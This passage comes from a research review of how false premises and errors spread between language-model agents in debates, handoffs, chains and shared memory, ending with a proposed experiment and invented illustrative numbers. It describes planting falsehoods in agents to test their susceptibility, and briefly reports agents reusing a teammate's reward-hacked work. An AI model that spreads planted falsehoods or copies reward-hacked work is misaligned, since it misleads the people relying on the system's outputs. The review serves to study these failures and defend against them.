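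An experiment that scored only the first answer would count this as a success for sharing full reasoning. But if the sender had written only "not covered", the receiver could have rejected that answer without seeing the wrong date.

### Looking for the premise itself

Among the studies of messages between agents, only *AgentCollabBench* and the work of Xie and colleagues directly measure premise uptake, by checking whether an agent's output relies on a planted falsehood. The others score answers, count false claims or label whole debates, so we can at most infer premise uptake from them.

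In six popular multi-agent frameworks, Xie and colleagues planted a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source in one agent's instructions. In five of them, every agent ended up adopting the notice, even in some systems that had agents assigned to review or test the work.

How far the notice spread depended on which agent had it first. In two frameworks organised around a coordinator, it reached every agent when the coordinator had it first. When an ordinary worker had it first, the adoption rate was 9.7% in one framework and 15.9% in the other.

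The researchers also fitted a model to the spread that estimates how readily agents pick up the falsehood and what share of adopters drop it each round. The fitted drop rate was between 0 and 2.5% per round. Even at 2.5%, an agent that heard nothing more about the notice would still have an even chance of believing it after about 27 rounds (0.975²⁷ ≈ 0.5). That suggests the falsehood is very persistent, but the agents may have had no way to tell that the notice was outdated, in which case relying on it was reasonable. The experiment also had no condition in which agents shared only conclusions.

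Xie and colleagues' claim that errors become harder to correct as work builds on them is plausible, but their measure doesn't test it. They counted the contaminated rounds before a correction, and the count rose from 1.0 for a correction at step 2 to 3.9 for one at step 6. A later correction will nearly always have more contaminated rounds before it, whether or not it works.

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, point out that teams can adopt and correct an error in different ways and still reach the same final answer. They ran teams of Qwen agents on the same question with and without a planted error, and had another model score how the content of each agent's input and output changed. These scores can reveal an error in the messages even when the final answer is right, but they don't establish that an agent relied on the error, because a message can also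 change when an agent disputes it.

### Right answers with wrong decisions behind them

Asking the receiver about a false premise can miss a lot when testing whether the premise lingers, as Tian and Rizoiu (2026) found in *Misinformation Without Triggers*. Their models learned falsehoods from training documents, not from peers, so the results show what can happen inside a model but not how often messages cause it.

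Researchers trained models on statements that gave countries the wrong capital, such as Berlin for France. The models then answered yes-or-no questions about whether a country's capital was among four listed cities. A fixed rule used seven of these answers to choose one of eight cities, so the choice could change only if the model's answers did.

After training on 500 false statements per country, two small Qwen2.5 models each still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 direct tests. But those apparently unharmed facts accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the smaller model switched from the true capital to the false one, and 12 of the 18 for the larger model. Between models trained only on true statements, the same facts accounted for about 3 such switches at the smaller size and 1.5 at the larger.

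The opposite mismatch also occurred. With 1,000 false statements per country, eight models preferred the false capital in at least 95.8% of direct tests but chose it in only 2.7% to 21.3% of games. Direct tests can therefore either hide or overstate a falsehood's effect on later decisions.

Tian and Rizoiu then used real Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, claiming that New South Wales police had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had in fact taken legal action against 183 people over the fires, but charged only 24 over deliberately lit ones. Of 36 answers from models trained on the posts, 15 included the claim that there had been arson arrests, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. The claim persisted even when the models no longer gave the inflated number, so checking only for the number would have missed this misleading claim.

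### Debates in which some agents read a false passage

In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) studied debates in which some agents have false information but none intends to deceive. They had Llama-3.3-70B write false facts that pointed towards wrong answers to 1,142 questions, then rewrite them in styles such as rumour and satire. For each question, agents had to choose which of two options filled a gap in a sentence, judge whether most people would consider an action ethical, or combine several facts to answer a factual question. The agents ran on Llama-3.3-70B, GLM-4.7-Flash or GPT-OSS-120B.

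A relevant false passage lowered the accuracy of an agent working alone by 12 to 43 points. Irrelevant passages and filler of similar length changed it by at most 6 points, except in one case where the change was 19. Extra text without a relevant claim thus did little harm to these larger models, though padding may have confused the small receiver in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues.

In the main debates, three copies of a model spoke in a fixed order for three to five turns, and none, one, two or all three had the false passage in their instructions. Each agent saw the current draft answer and recent messages, and had to say whether it agreed with the draft and, if not, explain why and improve it. Agents therefore saw each other's reasoning as well as answers, but those without the passage would learn the false fact only if a misinformed agent mentioned it. On the moral questions, the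 instructions also asked for only a letter as the answer, so those messages may have contained less reasoning. Becker and colleagues didn't test debates in which agents saw only answers.

The baseline for each debate was a majority vote among three agents that had the same passages but did not communicate. When one of the three agents was misinformed, debating was never significantly more accurate than voting without discussion. On the moral questions, debates that ended in a vote were 7 to 12 points less accurate than voting without discussion. The other two agents could have outvoted the misinformed one, but discussion gave it a chance to persuade them.

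However, when an uninformed agent disagreed with a peer, it was no more likely to adopt the peer's answer if that peer was the misinformed agent. The wrong answer spread because the misinformed agent disagreed with its peers far more often, in 50% to 93% of pairs, compared with 7% to 39% for uninformed agents.

Speaking order also had a large effect. Uninformed agents that disagreed with the misinformed agent adopted its answer 24% to 62% of the time when it spoke last, but at most 17% of the time when it spoke first. Selection may explain part of this difference. When the misinformed agent speaks first, the others see its draft before giving their own first answers, so those that still disagree have already resisted it once.

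### Whether discussion removed the error

Discussion helped most when misinformed agents were in the majority. For GLM and GPT-OSS, debate was up to 24 points more accurate than voting without discussion, and up to 29 points when the last speaker's answer decided the result. Llama's accuracy rose on some tasks and fell on others. But when all three agents had read the passage, debates were still 16 to 45 points less accurate than a single agent that hadn't read it.

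In debates among five agents on the gap-filling questions, only 10% to 36% of the misinformed agents that started with a wrong answer ended with the right one. The uninformed agents mostly won by outvoting them. These figures probably overstate how persistent an ordinary error would be, because the researchers used passages that two other models had judged to support the wrong answer. On two of the three tasks, those passages were several times more harmful than the rest. The passages also stayed in the misinformed agents' instructions, so the agents reread them every time they spoke.

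The researchers also tried adding a verifier, an agent that listed the claims in the discussion that the question itself didn't support. This never improved accuracy. Agents may keep a conclusion even after someone has challenged its premise, much as some receivers in the handoff study by Gong and colleagues quoted the right evidence but followed the peer anyway. But the verifier had little chance to help, because agents saw its report only when voting and when extracting a final answer from what they had already said. Warning agents from the start that extra information might be unreliable worked better. When all three agents were misinformed, the warning raised accuracy by up to 18 points under voting, and it didn't significantly reduce accuracy when the information was true.

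All these results count answers, so we can only infer whether an agent accepted the false premise. An uninformed agent that changed its answer may have accepted the premise or just followed its peer, and one that kept its answer may have accepted the premise without seeing that it mattered.

### Wrong framings that survive correction

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, looked for persistence in the record of each debate as well as in its final answer. They ran 7,300 debates among open-weight models ranging from Llama-3.2-3B to GPT-OSS-120B, on subjects including medicine, finance and coding. In most debates, agents first answered alone, then saw one another's answers, confidence and explanations.

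The researchers used a language model to help label what went wrong in the 3,211 debates that lasted more than one round and ended with a wrong answer. One label, "persistent wrong framing", meant that agents kept using a flawed interpretation or line of reasoning after a correction or an alternative had appeared. The label is broader than premise uptake because it includes cases where agents misread the question.

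Pitre and colleagues labelled 500 successful debates to see whether they had the same problems, and compared them with 2,277 of the failed ones, leaving out the coding tasks.

| Problem | Failed debates | Successful debates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Persistent wrong framing | 60% | 8% |
| Agreeing too early | 71% | 20% |
| Any reasoning or comprehension error | 35% | 35% |

Agents made reasoning errors equally often in failed and successful debates, so the two seem to differ mainly in whether the group recovered. But this correlation doesn't establish that persistent framing caused the failures. Hard questions could cause both, because agents that don't know enough to answer a question may also be unable to recognise a correction. The label for persistent framing is also closely tied to the outcome, since a group that drops its wrong framing will often find the right answer.

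The labelling makes the comparison even less reliable. The prompt for failed debates assumed that something had gone wrong, while the prompt for successful ones didn't reveal the outcome. Communication errors appeared in 34.6% of successes and 18.4% of failures, a difference that Pitre and colleagues attribute mostly to the prompts. They therefore interpret only large gaps. The gap between 60% and 8% is probably too large for the prompts to explain fully.

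The 8% represents about 40 debates in which the group reached the right answer but kept a wrong framing. As in the warranty example, scoring only the answers would have missed the problem, and a later task might have exposed it.

Pitre and colleagues have better causal evidence about what helps, because they ran some of the same questions under different designs. On two sets of questions that required combining facts, giving agents access to source passages cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% and made wrong framing less common. Changing the number of agents, their roles or their hierarchy had no detectable effect on wrong framing. More discussion among agents that lack the relevant evidence may do little except make them more confident. From the first round to the last, agents' stated confidence rose by 10.5 points in debates that ended in a wrong answer and by 5.5 in those that ended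 in a right one.

### Errors that fade along a chain

Errors don't always persist. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran chains of agents built on GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3-70B, in which each agent read the question and all the earlier responses before writing its own. They split every response into factual claims and scored each from 0 to 1, with higher scores for claims that the available evidence supported less well. In chains of three agents, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last.

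An average like this can fall even if agents repeat every false claim. Suppose the first response contains ten claims, four of them false. If the next agent repeats all ten and adds five true ones, the false share falls from 40% to about 27%, but all four false claims remain. Factual accuracy, which the researchers measured separately, also fell from 0.789 to 0.769, so the agents don't seem to have been mainly correcting errors. They may have softened or dropped doubtful claims, along with some accurate ones.

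Zhao and colleagues also tested passing an argument through an intermediary. On questions with a right answer, Qwen3-32B persuaded Hunyuan-7B of a wrong answer 54.2% of the time when it sent its argument directly. The rate fell to 19.6% when Llama-3-8B, a weaker model, relayed the argument in its own words. Zhao and colleagues suggest that Llama could accept the conclusion but couldn't reconstruct the reasoning well enough to convince another model. If so, the quality of the argument affected Hunyuan's answers, even though padding did much to persuade a different small model in their other tests.

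An intermediary can also make an argument more persuasive. In one chain on questions of opinion, relaying Hunyuan's argument through Llama raised its success rate only slightly, from 63.9% to 65.5%. The increases were larger in a test with longer chains, where Llama-3-8B wrote the original argument and DeepSeek-R1 was the final receiver. The table shows how often DeepSeek-R1 adopted the position Llama-3-8B had argued for.

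| Agents between sender and receiver | Questions of opinion | Questions with a right answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10.9% | 8.2% |
| One | 23.5% | 8.2% |
| Two | 31.7% | 8.2% |
| Two, in the opposite order | 22.2% | 10.0% |
| Three | 21.2% | 5.7% |

Persuasion on questions of opinion nearly tripled with two intermediaries and then fell with three. It hardly changed on questions with a right answer, so most of the growth was in opinions, which don't count as errors here. Restating an argument may make it sound more natural to the next model, which could matter more when there is no fact to check.

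These experiments measure only the final choice, which Zhao and colleagues note isn't the same as a lasting change of belief. An intermediary could drop the sender's conclusion but pass on the false premise behind it, and the measured persuasion rate would still fall.

### Premises saved for later

A false premise can cause errors for longer if an agent saves it. In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026), agents heard a false claim from a user and later attempted other tasks. On one group of tasks, they failed 43.4% of the time if they had saved the claim in memory, compared with 17.8% if it had stayed in the original chat. A peer's claim might have less influence than a user's, but the memory would work the same way.

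Correcting one saved claim can leave another in place. *KEEPER* (2026) describes an agent that wrongly noted that it was in a bathroom and that a metal pot contained an unknown substance. After new observations contradicted both claims, the agent corrected only its location, although it repeatedly saw that the pot was empty. The claim about the pot eventually became vague and disappeared without an explicit correction, while the location error came back. This is a single episode, but it closely resembles the case of the receiver that corrected the length of the warranty but kept the wrong start date.

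Marking shared work as wrong may not stop agents from reusing it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) found that agents often copied a teammate's improper work even when it was labelled rejected.

A falsehood can also return through search results. In the system studied in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026), an honest agent that accepts a fabricated claim can publish an article supporting it, which another agent may then find. The second agent could take the article for independent evidence, even though both agents rely on the same fabrication.

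Reading shared notes doesn't necessarily create more false beliefs, however. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) compared agents that could read a shared memory with agents that couldn't. In one family of commercial models, agents with access put forward 8.3 claims per test setting, up from 2.2 without it, but the number of false claims stayed at 0.5. Access mostly added agreement with falsehoods that the agents' own sources had already supplied. This added agreement could still do harm in a system that accepts a claim once enough agents support it, but the study didn't test that.

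## Experiments that would separate the two channels

Most of the experiments above changed at least two things at once. When Hao and colleagues added a wrong rationale to a wrong answer, they also made the message longer. Gong and colleagues reversed the conclusions of messages, but in their main version they also rewrote much of the reasoning. Zhao and colleagues replaced a sender's thinking with padding, but every message still contained an argument. Yang and colleagues mainly removed whole messages.

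An agent's error can reach a peer through its conclusion or its rationale, and these experiments do not show how much each contributes. A combined experiment could measure both by giving the same receiver the same questions and changing one aspect of the message at a time.

### Eight versions of one message

The receiver first answers each question alone three times, and the researcher keeps the questions it gets right at least twice. For each one, the researcher restarts the conversation from the receiver's right answer and adds one version of a peer's message. Every version comes with the same neutral request to answer again. The receiver also sees its own earlier working, so it has reasons for its own answer as well as for its peer's.

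For the question about 1 February and 1 March 1900, where the right answer is 28 days, the versions could look like this:

| Version | What the receiver reads from its peer |
| --- | --- |
| Re-ask | Nothing |
| Filler only | A paragraph with no answer and no reasons |
| Conclusion only | Answer: 29 days. |
| Conclusion with filler | The same paragraph. Answer: 29 days. |
| Rationale only | Every year divisible by 4 is a leap year, and 1900 is divisible by 4. |
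| Conclusion with rationale | Every year divisible by 4 is a leap year, and 1900 is divisible by 4. Answer: 29 days. |
| Sound steps, wrong final line | A century year is a leap year only if it divides evenly by 400, and 1900 doesn't. Answer: 29 days. |
| False premise, right answer | No year ending in 00 is a leap year, and 1900 ends in 00. Answer: 28 days. |

Asking the receiver again without any message shows how often it would have switched to 29 anyway. Sending it only filler shows whether extra text makes the receiver's answers less stable, even when the text doesn't suggest an answer.

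The conclusion-only version measures the effect of the bare answer. Adding filler as long as the flawed rationale shows whether length makes that answer more persuasive. Because the filler and rationale versions have the same length and answer, any difference in adoption between them should come from the reasons. Sending the rationale without its conclusion tests whether the reasons can lead the receiver to 29 when nobody has stated it.

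Pairing sound steps with a wrong final line tests whether the receiver uses the steps at all. If the receiver adopts the wrong answer, 29, as often as it does when filler replaces the steps, it is probably following only the final line. If it adopts 29 less often, the sound steps are helping it avoid the error. Gong and colleagues made small edits of this kind but had no filler version for comparison.

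The last version contains no wrong answer to copy. A receiver that accepts this version still answers 28, so only a later question can reveal that the receiver has adopted a false rule.

The experiment also has to measure how much correct messages help, because otherwise a receiver that ignored every message would look perfect. The researcher therefore collects questions that the receiver gets wrong and sends it the same kinds of message from a correct sender, with the right answer and a sound rationale. These questions will usually be harder, which could make the receiver easier to persuade. Questions that the receiver gets right in only two of its three runs can help control for difficulty, because the researcher can test the same question both ways, pairing the receiver's right answer with a wrong sender and its wrong answer with a correct sender.

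### Testing the premise with another question

To measure premise uptake, the researcher needs a follow-up question that depends on the premise but not on the first answer, such as "How many days will February 2100 have?" The right answer is 28, but a receiver that relies on the every-fourth-year rule will say 29.

The researcher should put this question to a copy of the receiver that has read the message but hasn't yet answered the original question. Otherwise, a receiver that has just written "29 days" might repeat the mistake only to stay consistent with that answer.

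The version with a false premise and a right answer needs a different follow-up, such as how many days February 2400 will have (29). Asking both follow-ups after every message shows which rule the receiver is using. A receiver that accepts the every-fourth-year rule will get 2100 wrong and 2400 right, and one that accepts the rule about years ending in 00 will do the reverse. The conclusion-only condition should also include both follow-ups, since a receiver may infer the false rule from the answer alone.

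### A worked example

The main quantities are simple differences:

effect of the rationale = adoption with both − adoption with conclusion and filler

effect of the conclusion = adoption with both − adoption with the rationale alone

premise uptake = error rate on the follow-up question

Some receivers will get the follow-up wrong without reading any message, so experimenters have to subtract the error rate on a re-ask with no message to find how much uptake the message caused.

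The table shows invented results for 500 questions the receiver had got right and 500 it had got wrong. The last column comes from messages by senders that had the right answer.

| Version | Adopts the wrong answer | Gets the follow-up wrong | Adopts the right answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Re-ask | 3% | 10% | 12% |
| Filler only | 4% | 10% | 12% |
| Conclusion only | 18% | 12% | 38% |
| Conclusion with filler | 20% | 12% | 40% |
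| Rationale only | 16% | 27% | 36% |
| Conclusion with rationale | 28% | 30% | 55% |
| Sound steps, wrong final line | 9% | 7% | – |

The rationale raises harmful adoption by 28 − 20 = 8 points, and the conclusion raises it by 28 − 16 = 12. Without the filler version, a researcher would have credited the rationale with 10 points, 2 of which come from length. The rationale also raises beneficial adoption by 55 − 40 = 15 points. These rates come from the earlier example, where sharing reasoning did more good than harm only when there were fewer than 1.875 questions open to harm for each question open to correction.

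The receiver gets the follow-up question wrong 30% of the time after reading the full message, compared with 12% after reading the conclusion with filler. This 18-point difference reflects the receiver adopting the rationale's premises more often, and it is more than twice the rationale's effect on the first answer. An experiment that scored only first answers would therefore miss most of the errors the rationale adds.

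When the steps are sound, the receiver adopts the wrong answer only 9% of the time, 11 points less than with filler. So this receiver reads the steps, but flawed ones still persuade it. Suppose it also gets its February 2400 question wrong 26% of the time after the message with a false premise and a right answer, and 8% of the time after a re-ask. That message would then have caused 18 points of premise uptake without making any first answer wrong.

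### Effects that don't add up

Compared with filler alone, the full message raises harmful adoption by 28 − 4 = 24 points, which is more than the 8 points for the rationale and the 12 for the conclusion put together. The rationale adds 12 points when no answer comes with it (16 − 4) but only 8 when one does. The gap between these is called the interaction:

interaction = both − conclusion with filler − rationale alone + filler alone = 28 − 20 − 16 + 4 = −4 points

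A negative interaction means that the two parts overlap. Some receivers would have switched after reading either one, and they can't switch twice.

Yang and colleagues tested four versions of 301 messages from 72 questions: the original, and versions with neutral text replacing the answer, the reasoning, or both. They measured how often Gemma solved the problem with each version. On hard mathematics problems, the interaction between answer and reasoning was −8.1 points (95% interval −15.6 to −1.9). On JEEBench, a set of exam problems, it was −0.5 points, and its sign was uncertain.

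Their results are hard to apply here because they measured how often answers were right, not how often the receiver adopted the sender's answer, and the "reasoning" they shared included the sender's stated confidence. They also ran each version only once. On most questions, the outcome hardly varied between versions, probably because the questions were so easy or so hard for Gemma that no message mattered. A new experiment would be more informative if it used questions that the receiver sometimes gets wrong.

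The interaction also depends on the scale used to measure adoption. Batra and colleagues designed their test to check, on a log-odds scale, whether the effects of answers and reasoning add up. Effects that add up exactly on that scale can still seem to overlap when measured in percentage points, because adoption can't rise above 100%.

### How many questions

Suppose the true adoption rates are 20% with filler and 28% with the rationale. A common standard is to use enough questions to detect such a difference 80% of the time, with a test that reports a difference only 5% of the time when there is none. The number of questions needed in each condition is

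n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. With p₁ = 0.20 and p₂ = 0.28, this gives 7.84 × 0.3616 / 0.0064, or about 443 independent questions per condition. If the receiver answers 70% of questions correctly, the researcher has to screen about 633 to find them. The benefit side is cheaper, since telling 40% from 55% takes only about 170 questions per condition.

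Using the same questions in both conditions usually reduces the number of questions needed. That number then depends on how often the two messages lead to different outcomes on the same question. Suppose that on 6% of questions the receiver adopts the wrong answer only with filler, and on 14% only with the rationale, which fits the same overall rates. The variance term falls from 0.3616 to 0.20 − 0.08² = 0.1936, and about 237 questions are enough.

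The interaction is much harder to detect because its estimate combines the random error of four conditions, and in the example it is only half as large as the rationale's effect. Without pairing, detecting it would take about 2,600 questions per condition.

Five agents answering the same question provide less information than five independent outcomes, because if one agent makes an error, the others will probably make it too. If r is the correlation between their outcomes, m agents provide as much information as m / [1 + (m − 1)r] independent ones. With five agents and a correlation of 0.5, that is about 1.7, so a researcher who needs 443 independent outcomes has to use about 266 questions, rather than the 89 that would be enough if the agents' outcomes were independent.

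We can estimate the size of this problem in Hao and colleagues' debate. In 3,277 cases, an agent had kept its answer when asked again. In 29.3% of those cases, the agent switched to a peer's answer after seeing its peers' answers. The researchers' 95% interval, which allowed for several agents sharing a question, ran from 27.5% to 31.2%. It would have been about 16% narrower if all the cases had been independent, so the 3,277 cases gave roughly as much precision as 2,300 independent ones. The loss of precision could easily be greater in other experiments.

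Cost is probably not the main obstacle. Hao and colleagues spent about $500 on their main GPT-4o experiments and another $700 on additional checks.

### When the rationale gives the conclusion away

If anyone can work out the conclusion from the steps, deleting the final line doesn't remove it. The rationale-only version then still contains both channels, which makes the effect of the conclusion look too small.

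The researcher can measure how often the shortened rationale reveals the writer's answer by showing it to another model with the question and asking which answer the writer reached. The model should also guess with filler in place of the rationale, since some wrong answers are easy to guess from the question alone.

In the worked example, suppose the model can identify the sender's wrong answer from the rationale on 300 of the 500 questions. The receiver, shown only the rationale, adopts that answer on 22% of those questions and on 7% of the other 200. If adoption with both the rationale and the conclusion is 28% in each group, stating the conclusion adds 6 points where the rationale had revealed the answer and 21 points where it hadn't, which averages to the overall effect of 12 points.

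It seems better to report the questions where the model guesses correctly separately from the rest. Dropping them would only partly solve the problem. In arithmetic and logic, almost any complete rationale reveals the answer, so the remaining questions would be unusual.

A rationale can also reveal an answer other than the one its sender chose. Gong and colleagues looked at 22 questions that required combining several facts and on which a wrong message from Kimi K2.6 had helped the receiver. In 86% of them, the right answer appeared in Kimi's reasoning. Deleting the conclusion from such a message may leave text that points towards the right answer. Having another model guess the answer from that text would detect this too.

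### Natural and planted errors

The researcher has to write some of the messages, since few senders will produce sound steps followed by a wrong conclusion. But receivers may respond differently to planted errors and natural ones. In Gong and colleagues' HotpotQA tests, step-by-step reasoning protected receivers much better against planted conflicts than against natural ones. On their MuSiQue questions, the share of right answers Kimi lost to natural errors fell from 14 of 15 to 10 of 18 when it reasoned step by step, and the share lost to planted errors fell from 14 of 15 to 12 of 18. With so few cases, it isn't clear that the type of error mattered on MuSiQue.

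As a precaution, researchers can start with mistakes that senders really made and edit the messages as little as possible. They can also send the unedited messages as an extra condition. If receivers adopt wrong answers equally often from the edited and unedited messages, the edited ones are probably a fair substitute.

Which model writes the messages also matters. In selected cases from Hao and colleagues, GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer 54.5% of the time when GPT-5.4 wrote the wrong rationales and 45.2% of the time when Qwen3-Max wrote them, although the two sets of cases were partly different. Using several models to write the messages would make the result less dependent on one model's style.

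### Choosing filler and answer positions

Filler text needs the same care. In three sets of selected cases, adoption rates with Hao and colleagues' generic text ranged from 20% to 39%, depending partly on how the text was phrased.

Batra and colleagues found an even larger difference between two kinds of filler. In their early-answer test, the share of Qwen agents that had settled on their new answer before writing anything was 43 points higher in debate than on a re-ask. When the researchers replaced the agent's own reasoning with neutral filler, the gap hardly changed. When they replaced it with reasoning about an unrelated question, the gap shrank to 4.6 points. Using only one kind of filler could lead a researcher to the wrong conclusion about what extra text does, so the experiment should include at least two.

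The researcher should also rotate the right and wrong answers through all the option letters, because the fixed positions in Zhao and colleagues' experiment made their padding result hard to interpret. If there are several peers, the researcher should rotate them too. In one test, Hao and colleagues used each of four arrangements of the peers' answers for 62 or 63 questions.

### Chance and selection

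Models often give different answers to identical requests. Hao and colleagues asked GPT-4o 198 hard science questions three times each, and its answers to 62 of them varied.

Labeling individual cases after one run of each condition is risky because a receiver's answer can change between runs by chance. Suppose a receiver has a 30% chance of adopting a wrong answer whether or not it sees a rationale. In 21% of cases (0.7 × 0.3), it will reject the bare answer but adopt the answer with a rationale. Looking only at those cases would suggest that the rationale had persuaded it. Comparing overall rates avoids this mistake, because in an equal share of cases the receiver will adopt the bare answer but reject the answer with a rationale.

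Running one condition twice also helps. Any difference between the identical versions must be due to chance, so the researcher can judge the other differences against it. The researcher should mix the conditions in random order too, in case the service that runs the model changes during the experiment.

Choosing questions by their results can also exaggerate the effect of a rationale. Hao and colleagues picked 145 cases in which GPT-4o had not adopted a wrong answer given without reasons, so the baseline adoption rate was 0% by construction, and a specific wrong rationale appeared to add 54.5 points. In the rerun, which also used somewhat different prompts and materials, it added only 26.9 points (72.4% compared with 45.5%). The new materials may explain part of the drop, but selection probably explains much of it.

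Selecting questions is sometimes legitimate. When testing small edits, Gong and colleagues kept only questions that the receiver could answer correctly, but they made this selection before showing the receiver either version of the message. To study the most susceptible cases, a researcher can identify them in one set of runs and measure the effect in a fresh set.

### More than one receiver

Results can also hold for only one receiving model. Compared with a bare assertion, generic text made GPT-4o more likely to adopt a wrong answer and made DeepSeek-V4-Flash less likely to do so. Averaging across the two models would have hidden both effects.

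The experiment therefore needs receivers from several developers, and each should start from its own answers. Each receiver must answer 443 questions per condition. Testing many combinations of receiver and task also makes false alarms more likely. Gong and colleagues tested nine, so they also checked their results at a stricter significance level of 0.05/9, or about 0.6%. At that level, telling 20% from 28% takes about 740 questions per condition.

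### Separating content from repetition and the peer label

A message from several peers differs from a plain statement not only in content but also in repeating the claim and attributing it to someone. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) separated these features in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* by adding them one at a time, so their audit is a useful model.

They tested four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 500 questions from each of three benchmarks. Each model answered a question in one to three sentences, then answered it again. Before the second answer, it saw either nothing new or a claim about the question presented in one of these ways:

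| Presentation | What it adds |
| --- | --- |
| Plain text with no source | The claim itself |
| The same text six times, still with no source | Repetition |
| Statements by six named people | Names and apparent speakers |
| The same, with one person called "team leader" or similar | Authority |

The claims were all correct, all incorrect, or an even mix. Language models then rated the second answers for truthfulness from 1 to 5. The four tested models rated answers on all three benchmarks, and GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini also rated answers on one of them.

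Repeating the claim changed the average rating by no more than 0.02 points. Adding named speakers lowered it by 0.07 to 0.15 points, and giving one of them a title lowered it by a further 0.03 to 0.04. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, too, stating the conclusion ten times had almost the same effect as stating it once. But Hu and Qu found that attributing a wrong answer to numbered people made it less persuasive, so the effect of a peer label may depend on its wording and the task.

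These averages appear to combine right, wrong and mixed claims, which could hide large effects. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the title lowered the average rating by only 0.03 points. Guerra and colleagues also used a separate program to estimate how strongly each answer supported the wrong claim. When all six people were wrong, the average estimate was 25.5% without a title and 39.7% with one. When all six were right, the title made almost no difference. An experiment on rationales should therefore report harm and benefit separately, in addition to any average.

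The speaker label still combines several features. Unlike the six anonymous lines, the six people have names, speak in the first person and appear to be separate sources. A further version could attribute all six statements to one person.

The audit used claims without reasons, so it doesn't measure what a rationale adds. To measure that, a researcher could send the conclusion with filler and the conclusion with the rationale, each with and without a peer label. If the rationale adds 8 points in both cases, the label doesn't change its effect, but if it does so only with the label, the receiver's trust in its peer is part of the explanation. The kind of label also matters, since Batra and colleagues found that identical text had a substantially different influence when they attributed it to the receiver itself, and that a stated track record mattered more than professional status in all three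 of their models.

In the audit, some judges rated the same answers differently when they could see what the peers had said, and their ratings didn't all shift in the same direction. Without an answer key, the judges gave 4 or 5 points to 73.3% of answers known to be right, compared with 97.5% when they had the key. If a model marks answers to the follow-up questions for premise uptake, it should therefore see the right answer but not the peer's message.

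### Groups and several rounds

In a group, each agent both receives and sends messages. After one round, agents that saw full reasoning will write different messages from those that saw only conclusions, so the researcher can no longer hold the messages fixed.

One experiment can save the first round and vary only whether the second-round messages contain the full reasoning or just the conclusion. All later rounds follow the same rules, so any difference in the outcome must start with that change. A second experiment can keep the same form in every round of a run, which is closer to what a builder would do but mixes the direct effect of a message with everything that follows from it.

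The starting answers have to match as well. Hao and colleagues took GPT-4o agents that had started with a wrong answer and controlled how many of their four peers had the right one. The agents ended with the right answer 5.6% of the time when no peer had it, 14.0% when one did, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. A small imbalance in starting answers could easily outweigh the effect of the rationale.

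A difference in who talks to whom could also confound a comparison between sharing full reasoning and sharing only conclusions. Saab and Abdallah (2026), in *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations*, had ten agents repeatedly choose among meaningless labels and try to match their partners. When agents remembered past exchanges but met only partners with similar preferences, 21 of 126 runs ended with everyone choosing the same label. Pairing the same participants at random raised this to 31, and spreading the same number of conversations more evenly across the group raised it to 78. Without memory, no runs ended in agreement under any of these pairings. The study did not measure accuracy, since no label was correct, but an experiment on message form has to keep the pairings and the memory the same.

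For groups, the main outcome is how strongly the agents' errors are correlated. If each agent is wrong with probability q, and two of them are both wrong with probability w, the correlation is

ρ = (w − q²) / [q(1 − q)]

Suppose three agents are each wrong 30% of the time in every condition, and only the overlap between their errors changes. The last column gives the equivalent number of independent voters, using the earlier formula 3/(1 + 2ρ).

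| Condition | Two agents are both wrong | Correlation | Equivalent independent voters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Re-ask | 12% | 0.14 | 2.3 |
| Conclusion-only sharing | 18% | 0.43 | 1.6 |
| Full-reasoning sharing | 24% | 0.71 | 1.2 |

Individual accuracy is 70% in all three rows, so measuring accuracy alone would show no difference between them. The re-ask is still necessary because agents that never communicate will also make some of the same mistakes on hard questions.

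This correlation only records whether answers are right or wrong, so it can't show whether wrong agents agree with one another. In Qu and colleagues' experiment, 56.8% of initially wrong answers moved to the peers' wrong answer when all the peers agreed on it, while about 20% changed to a different wrong answer when the peers were split or all right. The proposed experiment should therefore also count how often the whole group gives the same wrong answer, and how often all its members fail the follow-up question about the premise.

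For these outcomes, each group working on a question counts as one observation, however many agents it contains. If conclusion-only sharing left 6% of groups unanimously wrong and full reasoning left 10%, detecting the difference would take about 720 questions per condition. Batra and colleagues found differences of 3.1 to 7.4 points between debate and reconsidering alone, so a 4-point difference is plausible, but the difference between two forms of sharing could well be smaller.
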